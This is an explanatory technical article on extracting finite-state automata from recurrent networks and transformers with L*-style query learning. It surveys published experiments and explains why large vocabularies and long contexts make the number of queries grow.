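# Large vocabularies and long contexts as obstacles to extracting automata from language models

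## What does it mean to extract an automaton from a language model?

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all its tokens, usually tens of thousands or more, and its context is the preceding text it uses to compute these probabilities.

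Extracting an automaton from a language model means building a finite-state machine that behaves like the model, or like some part of it. A finite-state machine has a finite set of states and moves between them as it reads one symbol at a time. Its alphabet, Σ, is the set of symbols it can read, which for a language model is normally the whole vocabulary. The size of the alphabet is written |Σ|. People can read such a machine state by state, and standard algorithms can verify properties of it that they can't verify on the network itself. Extraction also reveals errors that ordinary testing misses. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) examined a network for recognising simple email addresses that had perfect accuracy on 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, they found that it wrongly accepted "25.net".

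### Three kinds of automaton

The simplest kind of automaton is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has finitely many states, including a start state, and for each state and symbol there is exactly one next state. Some states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a string if reading it leads from the start state to an accepting state. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) gives an example over the alphabet {0, 1} with two states, A and B. A is the start state, and only B is accepting. From either state, 0 leads to B and 1 leads to A. The string 010 is accepted because it leads to B, while 001 is rejected because it leads to A. This DFA accepts exactly the strings that end in 0. In this field, a "language" is a set of strings, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly that set.

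A probabilistic DFA, or PDFA, has states and transitions like a DFA, but instead of marking some states as accepting, it gives each state a probability distribution over the next symbol and stopping. For example, take a PDFA with two states over the letters a and b, where reading a always leads to state 2 and reading b always leads to state 1. State 1, the start state, assigns probability 0.5 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.2 to stopping. State 2 assigns 0.1 to a, 0.6 to b and 0.3 to stopping. The string "ab" then has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06.

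A weighted automaton is more general still. It computes a number for each string by multiplying a fixed starting row, one matrix per symbol, and a fixed final column. In a diagram, each arrow has a weight, and several arrows with the same symbol may leave one state. The automaton multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results. Suppose there are two states, each with a loop of weight 1 for both a and b, and an arrow of weight 1, marked a, from the first state to the second. A path that starts in the first state and ends in the second must cross at one of the a's, so there is one path for each a, and the automaton outputs the number of a's in the string. A DFA with one fixed number per state could not do this, because it has only finitely many outputs. The size of the matrices, here 2, is the automaton's dimension, which corresponds to the number of states in a DFA. Every PDFA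 is also a weighted automaton whose dimension is its number of states.

### Why states are classes of prefixes

A state stores only the information about the string so far that affects what can come next. It cannot store the whole string, because there are infinitely many strings and finitely many states.

Two prefixes are distinguishable if adding some continuation to both gives one string in the language and one outside it. A DFA that sent both prefixes to the same state would accept both strings or reject both, and so get one wrong. An exact DFA therefore needs at least one state for each class of indistinguishable prefixes. One state per class is also enough. Indistinguishable prefixes remain indistinguishable when the same symbol is added to both, because if a continuation distinguished the longer prefixes, the symbol followed by that continuation would distinguish the original ones.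 The classes themselves can therefore serve as states.

This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) uses the version in which a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many such classes, and the classes are the states of its smallest DFA. In the language of balanced brackets, exactly k closing brackets complete a string of k opening ones. So "(", "((", "(((" and so on all belong to different classes, and no DFA accepts exactly the balanced strings.

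### Learning the classes by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, finds the classes by putting two types of query to a "teacher" that knows the language. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string is in the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly the language. If it doesn't, the teacher must also return a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA classifies incorrectly.

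The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* run the algorithm on the strings of a's and b's in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner keeps a table whose rows are prefixes, one for each state found so far, and whose columns are test suffixes. Each cell holds the answer to a membership query on the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows must be distinguishable.

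At the start, the table's only row and only column are the empty string. The learner extends the row by each letter and asks whether "a" and "b" are in the language. Neither is, and nor is the empty string, so both extensions match the existing row. The table is therefore closed, meaning that each one-letter extension of a row matches some row. A closed table defines a DFA, which here has a single state and rejects every string. The teacher responds with the counterexample "bbb".

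To learn from bbb, the learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of it with the prefix that names the state the DFA has reached, and asks about each resulting string. The answer is yes for bbb itself, but no for bb, which results from replacing the first b with the empty string. The suffix bb therefore distinguishes b from the empty string, which the DFA had treated as equivalent. The learner adds b as a row and bb as a column.

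This table is closed too. It yields a DFA with two states that alternates between them at each b and still accepts nothing. The teacher can return bbb a second time. Now the swap after one b changes nothing (yes), while the swap after two b's puts the DFA back in its starting state and leaves a lone b (no). So bb becomes a row and b a column. Then the extension bbb has a row unlike any other, the table is not closed, and the learner closes it by making bbb a fourth state:

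| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by b | followed by bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| bb | no | yes | no |
| bbb | yes | no | no |

The string bbbb has the same row as the empty string, and appending an a never changes a row. The resulting automaton is a ring of four states. Reading a b moves it to the next state, reading an a leaves it in the same state, and the state reached by bbb is accepting. The teacher confirms this automaton on the third equivalence query.

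Since each counterexample reveals at least one new class, and the rows can never outnumber the classes, the process has to end if the language is regular. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. (With numbers in the cells, the infinite version of this table is the Hankel matrix, which does the same job for weighted automata.)

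### What the model can be asked about

The algorithm needs a teacher, and a trained network can serve as one. Before querying the network, researchers have to choose which of its behaviours the automaton should copy. There are three usual targets.

The easiest case is the language of a yes/no classifier. Weiss and colleagues worked with recurrent networks trained to accept or reject strings. Such a network reads a string symbol by symbol and updates a vector of numbers at each step. Running the network on a string answers a membership query. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the same setup to transformers, the architecture of most current language models.

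A language model that generates text does not accept or reject strings. One could try to use the set of all strings it can produce, but a standard model gives every token a probability above zero at every step, so that set contains every string, and the one-state DFA that describes it is useless. Dropping unlikely tokens, as people commonly do when generating text, avoids this problem. Suppose the rule is to drop any next token with probability below 0.05, and suppose that after "The cat" the model gives "sat" 0.55, "slept" 0.30, "ran" 0.08, the end-of-text marker 0.04 and "sang" 0.03. The set then excludes every string that begins with "The cat sang". It also excludes "The cat" by itself, because the end marker is below the cut-off. If the end marker has probability 0.5 after "The cat sat", the set includes that string, provided that "The" and "cat" also survived the cut-off at their own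 steps.

The set of strings that pass this test at every step is the model's truncated support. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) defines it for any cut-off rule, including the common one that keeps only the k most likely tokens. Answering a membership query takes little computation. After each prefix of the string, we compute the next-token probabilities and check that the next token passes the cut-off, and at the end of the string we check the end marker the same way. The truncated support depends on the rule, so a cut-off of 0.02 instead of 0.05 gives a different language and possibly a very different DFA. It also doesn't distinguish between "sat" at 0.55 and "ran" at 0.08, since both pass the cut-off.

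To keep that difference, extraction has to target the model's full distribution and produce a PDFA or a weighted automaton. *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) treats a language model as a function that maps each string to a distribution over the possible next symbols and stopping. A membership query returns this distribution, and the cells of the L* table store distributions instead of yes or no. Two prefixes are equivalent if they lead to matching distributions after every continuation.

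"Matching" is hard to define because a trained network will hardly ever produce exactly equal numbers after two different prefixes, so requiring exact equality would make nearly every prefix a separate state. If distributions instead match when they differ by at most 0.15, then 0.4 matches 0.5 and 0.5 matches 0.6, but 0.4 does not match 0.6, so the grouping depends on arbitrary choices. Carrasco and colleagues prefer rules that sort distributions into fixed boxes, for instance by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into thirds and checking which third each probability falls in. All three numbers then share a box, and the states are well defined. The borders remain arbitrary (0.33 and 0.34 fall in different thirds), but the version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem that they prove for such rules gives L* a definite target. Their algorithm is guaranteed to stop whenever the number of classes is finite.

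### The question nobody can answer exactly

Membership queries are easy for all three targets, but equivalence queries are not. L* needs equivalence queries or some substitute for them, because infinitely many languages agree with any finite list of membership answers. Bhattamishra and colleagues give the example of a language that contains every string of N zeros and ones except one. The learner has to find the missing string by trial and error, and may need 2^(N−1) − 1 queries even if each answer also reveals which next symbols can still lead to acceptance.

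For neural networks, answering an equivalence query exactly is either impossible in general or infeasible in the worst case, depending on the network. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that equivalence between a PDFA or weighted automaton and a general recurrent language model with a common type of unit (ReLU) is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem finite but still very large. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each can be written as a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states, which for 50 values of 16 bits comes to 2^800. It also proves that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts at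 least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, and under standard assumptions takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This is about the simplest equivalence query possible, since it amounts to checking whether the network agrees with the one-state DFA that rejects everything.

In practice, people usually test equivalence by drawing random strings, comparing the automaton with the model on each, and accepting the automaton if the two never disagree. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) applies this test to tree-shaped inputs and draws (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) samples for the i-th equivalence query. With this many samples, the probability of ever accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the distribution is below δ. If both are set at 0.01, the first query needs about 530 samples and the tenth about 1,150, which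 takes little compute. But the guarantee applies only to the distribution that was sampled, so an automaton can pass and still be wrong on every string of a type that the sampler almost never draws.

Results on balanced brackets show how much the choice of equivalence test can matter. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on balanced strings over 28 symbols (the letters a to z and two brackets), where a random string is almost never balanced. With random sampling as the equivalence test, the DFAs extracted in 400 seconds handled nesting only to depth 2 for one network and depth 3 for the other. Weiss and colleagues also tried a search that groups the network's hidden vectors coarsely into a second automaton, looks for strings on which the two automata disagree, and runs the network on those strings to see which automaton is right. If the DFA is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise,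 the search makes the grouping finer. In the same amount of time, this search reached depth 8 for both networks, and for one of them it also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. However, agreement between the two automata does not prove that either one matches the network.

Testing can establish fidelity, which is how closely the automaton matches the model on a stated set or distribution of strings. For generated text, the natural distribution is the model's own output. Bhattamishra and colleagues sample strings from the model and refine the DFA until it agrees with the model at every prefix of every sample, both on whether the string may stop there and on which tokens may follow. When the model allows a token that the DFA treats as a dead end, they let the model finish the string and use the result as a counterexample. Checking every prefix reveals flaws that the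 samples alone would hide. Some of their models had learned simple languages imperfectly, and although every string those models generated was correct, the extracted DFAs led to strings that the models wrongly allowed or ruled out. If the truncated support is regular, the method guarantees that the DFA is probably right, at every prefix, on nearly all the strings the model generates. The guarantee does not extend to prompts typed by users, which may be unlike anything the model would write.

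## How small are the alphabets and strings in published extractions?

The best-documented extractions use alphabets of 2 to 60 symbols, and their strings are mostly no longer than 100 symbols. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is more than 800 times the size of the largest of these alphabets.

Most of the evidence comes from five papers. Weiss and colleagues extracted DFAs from recurrent classifiers in 2017 and repeated the work on a larger scale in a 2022 journal version. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) extracted PDFAs from recurrent networks that predict the next symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) extracted automata from BERT, a transformer used here to classify whole strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues extracted DFAs from transformers that generate strings. String lengths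 in the table refer to training strings, except for Bhattamishra and colleagues, where they refer to the strings used for extraction.

| Study | Network and languages | Symbols | States in target | States extracted | Longest strings | Outcome and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues, 2017 | Recurrent, 7 Tomita languages | 2 | up to 5 | same as target | 22 | Exact, under 2 s each |
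| same | Recurrent, balanced brackets | 28 | infinitely many | brackets to depth 8 | 81 | Partial after 400 s |
| same | Recurrent, digits in order | 31 | 7 | 118 | 43 | Unfinished after 400 s |
| same | Recurrent, simple lists | 8 | 6 | 441 | 74 | Unfinished after 400 s |
| Weiss and colleagues, 2022 | Recurrent, 30 random languages | 3 or 5 | 5 or 10 | 5 to 76 on average | 100 | Most finished within 30 s |
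| Weiss and colleagues, 2019 | Recurrent, 3 small PDFAs | 2 or 5 | 4 to 9 | same as target | varied | Exact structure, 15 to 73 s |
| same | Recurrent, 10 SPiCe data sets | 4 to 60 | unknown | 1 to 5,000 | varied | Nearly all unfinished, up to 2.5 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | BERT, 16 regular languages | up to 2 | mostly under 10 | up to about 30 | varied | Full agreement on 8 of 16 |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026 | Well-trained transformers, 10 languages | 2 to 8 | 3 to 86 | same as target | 80 | Exact, often under 1 s for the smallest |
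| same | Imperfect transformers, 4 languages | 2 to 6 | 2 to 41 | 26 to 189 | 80 | Larger than target, exposing errors |

In nearly every row, the researchers chose a formal language first, generated strings from it, trained a network on them, and then compared the extracted automaton with the known answer. This makes success easy to check, and it also means that a small automaton exists whenever the language is regular and training goes well. For a model trained on text, a small automaton may not exist. Only some of the SPiCe data sets in the table come from natural sources, and the results on them are much worse.

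### Recurrent networks and small random languages

The Tomita languages, a benchmark since 1982, are seven simple sets of binary strings, such as the strings that never contain 000. Because they proved so easy, Weiss and colleagues also generated 54 random DFAs, with either 5 states and 3 or 5 letters, or 10 states and 3 letters, and trained a network on each. With a 30-second limit, 36 of the 54 extractions recovered the target language exactly.

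Even with alphabets this small, two extra letters could make extraction time out. For the smallest LSTM networks and targets with 5 states, extraction over 3 letters took about 3 seconds and produced automata with 5, 5 and 6 states. Over 5 letters, all three runs hit the time limit, with 68, 59 and 115 states. These automata still agreed with their networks on more than 99.7% of test strings, so the extra states mostly described rare deviations from the target.

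The journal version gives a steadier estimate because Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks on 30 random DFAs. For targets with 5 states, going from 3 letters to 5 multiplied the average extraction time by 1.8 to 3.3, depending on the type and size of the network. Networks that had learned less accurately also yielded larger automata. On targets with 10 states and 3 letters, the smallest networks reached only 91% to 94% accuracy and yielded 68 to 76 states on average, while the largest learned the languages perfectly and yielded exactly 10. With 10 letters and 10 states, the small and medium networks failed to learn the languages, and extraction from them did not finish in time.

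They also tested the automata on random strings of 1,000 symbols, where agreement was about as high as on strings of 50. This shows that the networks did not drift over long inputs, but not that the method could discover a dependency that appears only after hundreds of symbols. A DFA with 10 states has to revisit a state within 10 steps, so a long string mostly repeats the same few transitions. The longest counterexample in any of the 180 extractions had only 20 symbols.

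### Small languages with large automata

An extracted automaton can be large even when the target is small. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, each at least once, with lowercase letters scattered among them. A DFA needs seven states for this: a start state, one for each digit, and a dead state. The network classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, and after 9.5 seconds L* proposed the right seven-state DFA. But 85 seconds later, the search for counterexamples found that the network accepted "aca11", which lacks the digits 2 to 5. The search then found more errors, and it was still finding disagreements between the DFA and the network when the 400-second limit ran out. By then the DFA had 118 states.

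The DFA extracted for simple lists in the JSON data format, which used only 8 symbols, was even larger. It had 441 states, while the target needs 6. Alphabet size alone therefore does not predict the size of the automaton. In both cases the DFA agreed with the network on every training string. L* adds a state only when it has found strings that require it, so the extra states reflected what the networks had actually learned.

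Extraction can also fail outright. The email network that wrongly accepted "25.net" had an alphabet of 38 symbols. The last DFA extracted from it had 134 states and agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. Weiss and colleagues mention that some networks lead to DFAs of more than 30,000 states if nobody stops the extraction.

### Sequence data without a known automaton

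The 2019 experiments come closest to ordinary language modelling. A membership query returns the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it, and two prefixes match if all the corresponding probabilities in their rows differ by at most a tolerance, usually 0.1. Matching alone does not determine the groups, so Weiss and colleagues form groups in which every pair matches, then split them until each symbol leads from any given group to only one group. To limit the table's size, they usually ignore continuations with probability below 0.01 and stop at 5,000 prefixes and 100 suffixes. Even if a run stops early, the PDFA is within the tolerance on every prefix in the table.

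The algorithm recovered the structure of three small target PDFAs from networks that had learned them. These PDFAs had 9, 5 and 4 states and required memory of arbitrarily old symbols, for instance whether the number of 0s so far was even.

The SPiCe data sets, from a 2016 competition in predicting the next symbol, were much harder. They include artificial sequences as well as data from natural language, software and biology. Weiss and colleagues compared their PDFAs with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from the last few symbols alone (here at most five) by counting what followed them in 5 million samples from the network. The error in this table is the share of positions at which the extracted model and the network disagree about the most likely next symbol:

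| Data set | Symbols | States in PDFA | Error of PDFA | Error of best n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 152 | 9.3% | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 7 | 20 | 4,996 | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| SPiCe 9 | 11 | 4,992 | 50.3% | 12.3% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 5,000 | 59.3% | 28.5% |

The artificial data set SPiCe 1 has the same number of symbols as SPiCe 7, but their results differ greatly. On seven of the ten data sets, the PDFA had between 4,987 and 5,000 states. Except for prefixes of counterexamples, the algorithm adds a prefix to the table only if its row matches no existing row, so it was still finding new states when it reached the limit.

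An n-gram is a PDFA whose states are the possible recent contexts. The good n-gram results therefore show that automata can approximate these networks, but the successful ones are large. The best n-gram for SPiCe 6, for example, has 127,817 table entries. N-grams also keep only the last few symbols, which is why they had error rates of 12% to 19% on the three small PDFAs whose predictions can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back.

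Large alphabets also make the tolerance hard to choose. On SPiCe 1, a tolerance of 0.1 led the algorithm to accept a single-state automaton with an error of 37.6%. The version with 152 states required a tolerance of 0.05 and no cut-off for unlikely continuations. With 20 symbols, the average probability of a symbol is only about 0.05, so a difference of 0.1 is large. Weiss and colleagues first tried setting the tolerance to 1 divided by the number of symbols, which would be 0.00002 for 50,000 tokens. They found that 0.1 often separated states well even for their larger alphabets, but those had at most 60 symbols.

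When the paper was under review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected that it covered only SPiCe 0 to 3 and left it unclear how the method would scale (NeurIPS, 2019). The final version added six data sets, and n-grams beat the extracted PDFAs on all six. The summary of the reviews praised the ideas but judged that the methods "appear not yet to be practical" (NeurIPS, 2019).

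### From recurrent networks to transformers

Unlike a recurrent network, BERT processes all the symbols of a string together, so it has no step-by-step state to compare with an automaton's. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a recurrent network to imitate BERT's answers and its final internal vector, then applied the 2017 extraction method to that network.

One study extracted DFAs from BERT for 16 regular languages, using roughly a thousand strings for each, about half of them in the language. The extracted DFA agreed with BERT on every string for eight languages and on at least 95% of strings for four more. For the other four, agreement was between 69% and 76%. BERT had failed to learn those four languages and classified their strings with about chance accuracy.

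Where BERT struggled, the extracted automata had around 30 states, although the targets typically had fewer than 10. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers memorise sequences when they cannot find the rule, but the evidence is weak because the extra states could also come from the recurrent network trained to imitate BERT. For binary numbers divisible by 3, that network agreed with BERT on only 65% of strings. The result for parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) is also hard to interpret, because the network matched BERT on 50% of strings but the DFA extracted from the network matched BERT on 99.6%.

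Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by querying the transformer directly. Their extension of L* checks the DFA against the model at every prefix, using one label for whether the string may stop and one for each possible next symbol. If the two disagree about stopping, the prefix itself is a counterexample. If the DFA allows a symbol that the model rules out, the algorithm follows the DFA from that symbol to an accepting state, which gives a string that the DFA accepts and the model does not. If the model allows a symbol that the DFA rules out, the model completes the string, which Bhattamishra and colleagues call a generative query.

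They tested the algorithm on 11 languages: six Tomita languages, parity, and four languages of balanced brackets with limited nesting. For the bracket languages, each DFA state has to record which brackets are open and in what order. With n types of bracket there are nⁱ possibilities at depth i, so a language with maximum depth k needs 1 + n + n² + … + nᵏ states, plus one dead state. Two types with maximum depth 2 need 8 states, and four types with maximum depth 3 need 86, the largest target in the study.

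The transformers had 8 layers and a context window of 250 symbols. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 strings of at most 80 symbols from each model and dropped unlikely symbols with a cut-off rule based on a threshold of 0.05. They repeated every extraction ten times. For the 86-state language, 10 sampled strings yielded 37 states on average, 100 yielded 85.6, and 1,000 yielded all 86 in every run. The three smaller bracket languages needed at most about 100 strings.

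The extra labels were essential for this. With only yes/no labels, ordinary L* failed to recover the three bracket languages in the comparison, even from 1,000 strings. About 99.5% of those strings were in the language, so L* had very few examples of strings outside it. With the extra labels, every sampled string also shows which symbols are disallowed at each step. On the bracket languages, at least 83% of the counterexamples came from the model's completions.

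The flawed models mentioned earlier, whose sampled strings were all correct, had much larger automata: 26 states instead of 2 for parity, 28 instead of 4 for one Tomita language, 87 instead of 41 for brackets with three types and depth 3, and 189 instead of 8 for brackets with two types and depth 2. The last of these, for example, wrongly allowed an unmatched "]" after eight correctly closed pairs. For parity, extraction took under 10 seconds, and listing 1,000 strings on which the DFA differed from the target took another 16 seconds. The model itself was wrong on 987 of them. Longer training removed such errors for every language except parity, where Bhattamishra and colleagues kept the flawed model as an illustration.

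### Obstacles to extraction from large language models

Bhattamishra and colleagues name three obstacles to using their algorithm on large language models: the number of states, the size of the vocabulary, and the possibility that the truncated support is not regular.

They consider targets of more than a few thousand states difficult for the current algorithm. With poorly trained models, it found about 1,000 states and then failed to finish after a day. A richer language can easily require that many states. By the formula for brackets, 30 bracket types (60 symbols) and depth 3 would require 27,932.

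The algorithm has to check what every symbol does in every state, so a larger vocabulary slows it down. This hardly matters with at most 8 symbols, but it does with tens of thousands of tokens. When the same researchers turned to large language models, they restricted the output to a few symbols.

If the truncated support is not regular, the algorithm loses its guarantee and might not finish even one query, because a model asked to complete a string could keep allowing more symbols without ever allowing the end marker. This never happened in their experiments. They suspect that the models learned in training to end strings after a certain number of steps. The training strings averaged fewer than 40 symbols.

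## How does the number of queries grow with the vocabulary?

The number of queries needed to build an automaton is proportional to the vocabulary size, |Σ|. This makes extraction from language models demanding but still feasible for a few hundred states. The main obstacle is checking the automaton exhaustively. If the model could have up to e states that the automaton lacks, the number of test strings grows like |Σ| to the power e + 1, so each additional missing state multiplies the work by |Σ|. Exhaustive checking is therefore infeasible once e is 2 or more.

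### The cost of building

A DFA with n states has n|Σ| transitions, one for each state and symbol, and the learner has to find out where each one leads. L* does this by adding a table row for every one-symbol extension of a state's prefix. Mens and Maler (2015), in *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets*, run L* on a language over the symbols 1 to 5. When the string "1" becomes a state, the table gains the rows 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the same step would add 50,257 rows, one for each token.

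Each row has one cell per test suffix, and filling each cell takes one query. With |T| suffixes, the table needs about n|Σ||T| queries. Since |T| yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^|T| states, 100 states require at least 7 suffixes. A learner that adds one suffix for each new state ends up with almost 100 suffixes. For 100 states and GPT-2's vocabulary, the table therefore needs between 35 million and 500 million queries, which take between one hour and 14 hours at 10,000 short queries per second.

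Bhattamishra and colleagues found that filling such a table is the slowest part of their algorithm once there are thousands of states and thousands of suffixes. With 1,000 of each, the table has 8 million cells for 8 symbols and 50 billion for 50,257 tokens. Filling the larger table would take 58 days at the same speed. Their program stores the 100,000 most recently used answers to avoid repeating queries. They also suggest sending queries to the model in batches, since the cells can be filled in any order. Both measures save time, but neither reduces the number of different cells.

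The original version of L* needs even more queries, because it turns every prefix of a counterexample into a row. If the longest counterexample has m symbols, there can be about nm such rows, each with |Σ| extensions and up to n suffixes. The total is on the order of |Σ|n²m queries, the bound that *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives for L*.

Later algorithms removed m from the main term. In the example with the ring of four states, the learner replaced longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample until the answer changed. Rivest and Schapire showed that binary search finds this point faster. The learner replaces the first half, checks whether the answer has changed, and continues in the half that contains the change. A counterexample of 1,000 tokens then takes about 10 queries instead of up to 1,000.

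Kearns and Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree, in which each inner node is a suffix and each leaf is a state. To find where a transition leads, the learner starts at the root and uses each answer to choose the next suffix. For the ring of four states, it could first ask whether the extended prefix is itself in the language. If so, the state is bbb. If not, the learner appends b and asks again, and a yes means the state is bb. After a second no, it appends bb instead to distinguish between the last two states. This takes one to three queries per transition, while the table always takes three. For 100 states, a well-balanced tree needs at most 7 queries per transition, but a lopsided one can need 99.

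More recent algorithms improve on this idea: TTT keeps the suffixes in the tree short, and L# stores all answers in one tree of strings so it can reuse them. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, 2023) reports that the most efficient algorithms all need on the order of |Σ|n² + n log m queries. Better data structures have reduced the number of queries per transition, but the number of transitions is still n|Σ|.

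The benchmarks in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021), which introduced L#, include a small machine with 4 states and 14 inputs, and so 56 transitions. TTT used 149 queries on average to build the automaton, and L# used 146. A version of L# that chooses each input after seeing the previous output used only 96, or 1.7 per transition.

The length of the queries matters as well as their number, because a language model takes longer to read longer strings. On the same machine, Rivest and Schapire's method made only 132 queries but used 1,214 input symbols, compared with 484 symbols for L#. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) gives a bound of |Σ|n²m + nm log m on the total number of symbols, which is also linear in the size of the alphabet.

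The same holds for automata with weights. In *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages*, Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024) prove that their algorithm runs in time proportional to at most n⁴m²|Σ|. This bound doubles when the vocabulary size |Σ| doubles, but grows 16-fold when the number of states n doubles.

Linear growth can still be a practical problem. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, tested L# on models of components in chip-making machines. The largest had 115 states and fewer than 10,000 transitions. After a million input symbols, including those used for testing, L# had found only 27 of the states. Most inputs in such systems just produce an error. When the researchers told a modified algorithm exactly which strings lead to errors, it found all 115 states with about 8,400 symbols. (Skipping improbable tokens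 saves queries to a language model for the same reason.)

### A lower bound from counting

No algorithm can remove the factor |Σ| in general, because there are too many possible automata. Each of the n|Σ| transitions can lead to any of the n states, which gives n^(n|Σ|) combinations. Identifying one of them takes log₂ of that number, or n|Σ| log₂ n bits of information. A yes/no query yields at most one bit, so most automata require about that many queries.

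This count treats two automata as different even if they differ only in the names of their states. Correcting for that subtracts less than the n log₂ n bits that a single symbol contributes. With two symbols, the correction lowers the figure for 100 states from about 1,300 bits to about 800, but it is negligible for a large vocabulary. A counterexample can carry more than one bit, but when no teacher knows the answer, the learner has to find counterexamples with ordinary queries too.

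The table below shows the results for 100 states. Newer models often have larger vocabularies than GPT-2. For example, Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

| 100 states | 2 symbols | GPT-2, 50,257 tokens | Gemma 3, about 262,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 200 | 5.0 million | 26 million |
| Bits, by the simple count | 1,300 | 33 million | 174 million |
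| Queries with a balanced tree, at most | 1,400 | 35 million | 183 million |
| Queries for the hardest machines, at least | 2,450 | 123 million | 642 million |

A balanced tree comes close to the simple count, so there is little left to gain on automata that have such a tree. The last row comes from a theorem of Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager about machines that have no balanced tree. In these machines, the states form a line, and the symbol a moves one step along it. Every other symbol jumps from a state in the first half to some state in the second half, and the learner has to find out where each jump lands. One transition in the machine outputs 1, and all others output 0. To test a guess, the learner makes the jump, adds the number of a's that would lead from the guessed state to the transition that outputs 1, and checks whether a 1 appears. If it doesn't, the learner has ruled out only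 the guessed state.

With n/2 possible targets, each jump can take n/2 − 1 queries. For even n, the total is (|Σ| − 1) × n/2 × (n/2 − 1), about four times the bound that Balcázar and colleagues proved in 1997. In this theorem, an equivalence query can replace n/2 − 1 ordinary queries. But L* and L# never need more than n − 1 counterexamples, so for 100 states, equivalence queries save fewer than 5,000 of the 123 million queries.

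Questions that split the candidates evenly keep the growth linear. A learner that could rule out only one automaton at a time might need about 2^(n|Σ| log₂ n) attempts, one for each automaton. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) studies a teacher that may answer "don't care" to a membership query. The paper's upper bound on the number of automata the learner proposes is of this exponential order, but the algorithm solved almost all of one set of benchmarks within 200 seconds each.

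The lower bounds apply to automata in which any token may behave differently from any other. If thousands of tokens always lead from a given state to the same next state, there are far fewer possible automata, and a learner that knew which tokens behaved alike could use far fewer queries.

### What a full distribution reveals

The counting argument for yes/no answers does not apply directly to a language model, because a single query returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is much more than one bit.

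The extra information can greatly reduce the number of queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider languages that contain exactly one string of N zeros and ones. With yes/no answers, a learner may have to try 2^N − 1 strings, which is over a million for N = 20. If each answer also shows which symbols can still lead to acceptance, the learner can read off the first symbol, query a string that starts with it, read off the second, and so on. This takes at most N + 1 queries, or 21 for N = 20.

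A full distribution can also identify a state in one call. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager prove that L# can need more than (|Σ| − 3)n(n − 1) queries when the alphabet is larger than the number of states. In their construction, every state except the start state has its own symbol whose output identifies it, and most transitions lead back to the start. To recognise the start state, L# has to rule out all the others one by one. For 100 states and GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes about 500 million queries. If each call returned the outputs for all symbols, one call would identify the state, and about 5 million calls would be enough in total.

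Those 5 million calls remain because a distribution gives the probability of each next token but not the state to which that token leads. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022), which presents the learning algorithm QuaNT, includes an example PDFA over the symbols 0 and 1 with four states but only three different distributions. The states reached by "0" and "10" have the same distribution, but a 1 leads from the first state to the second, and from the second to a state with a different distribution. A single call after "0" or "10" can't reveal this, so the learner has to append the 1 and call the model again.

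In general, a learner has to try every transition at least once, unless it has another way to determine where the transition leads. If two automata differ only in where one token leads from one state, any string that avoids this transition gives the same results in both, however detailed the answers are. QuaNT tries every transition by extending each state's prefix by each symbol, querying the distribution, and using a discrimination tree to find the matching state. Each node of this tree can have many branches, one for each type of distribution, so the tree is often shallow. On randomly generated PDFAs, QuaNT was orders of magnitude more efficient than a method that used a table and a tolerance.

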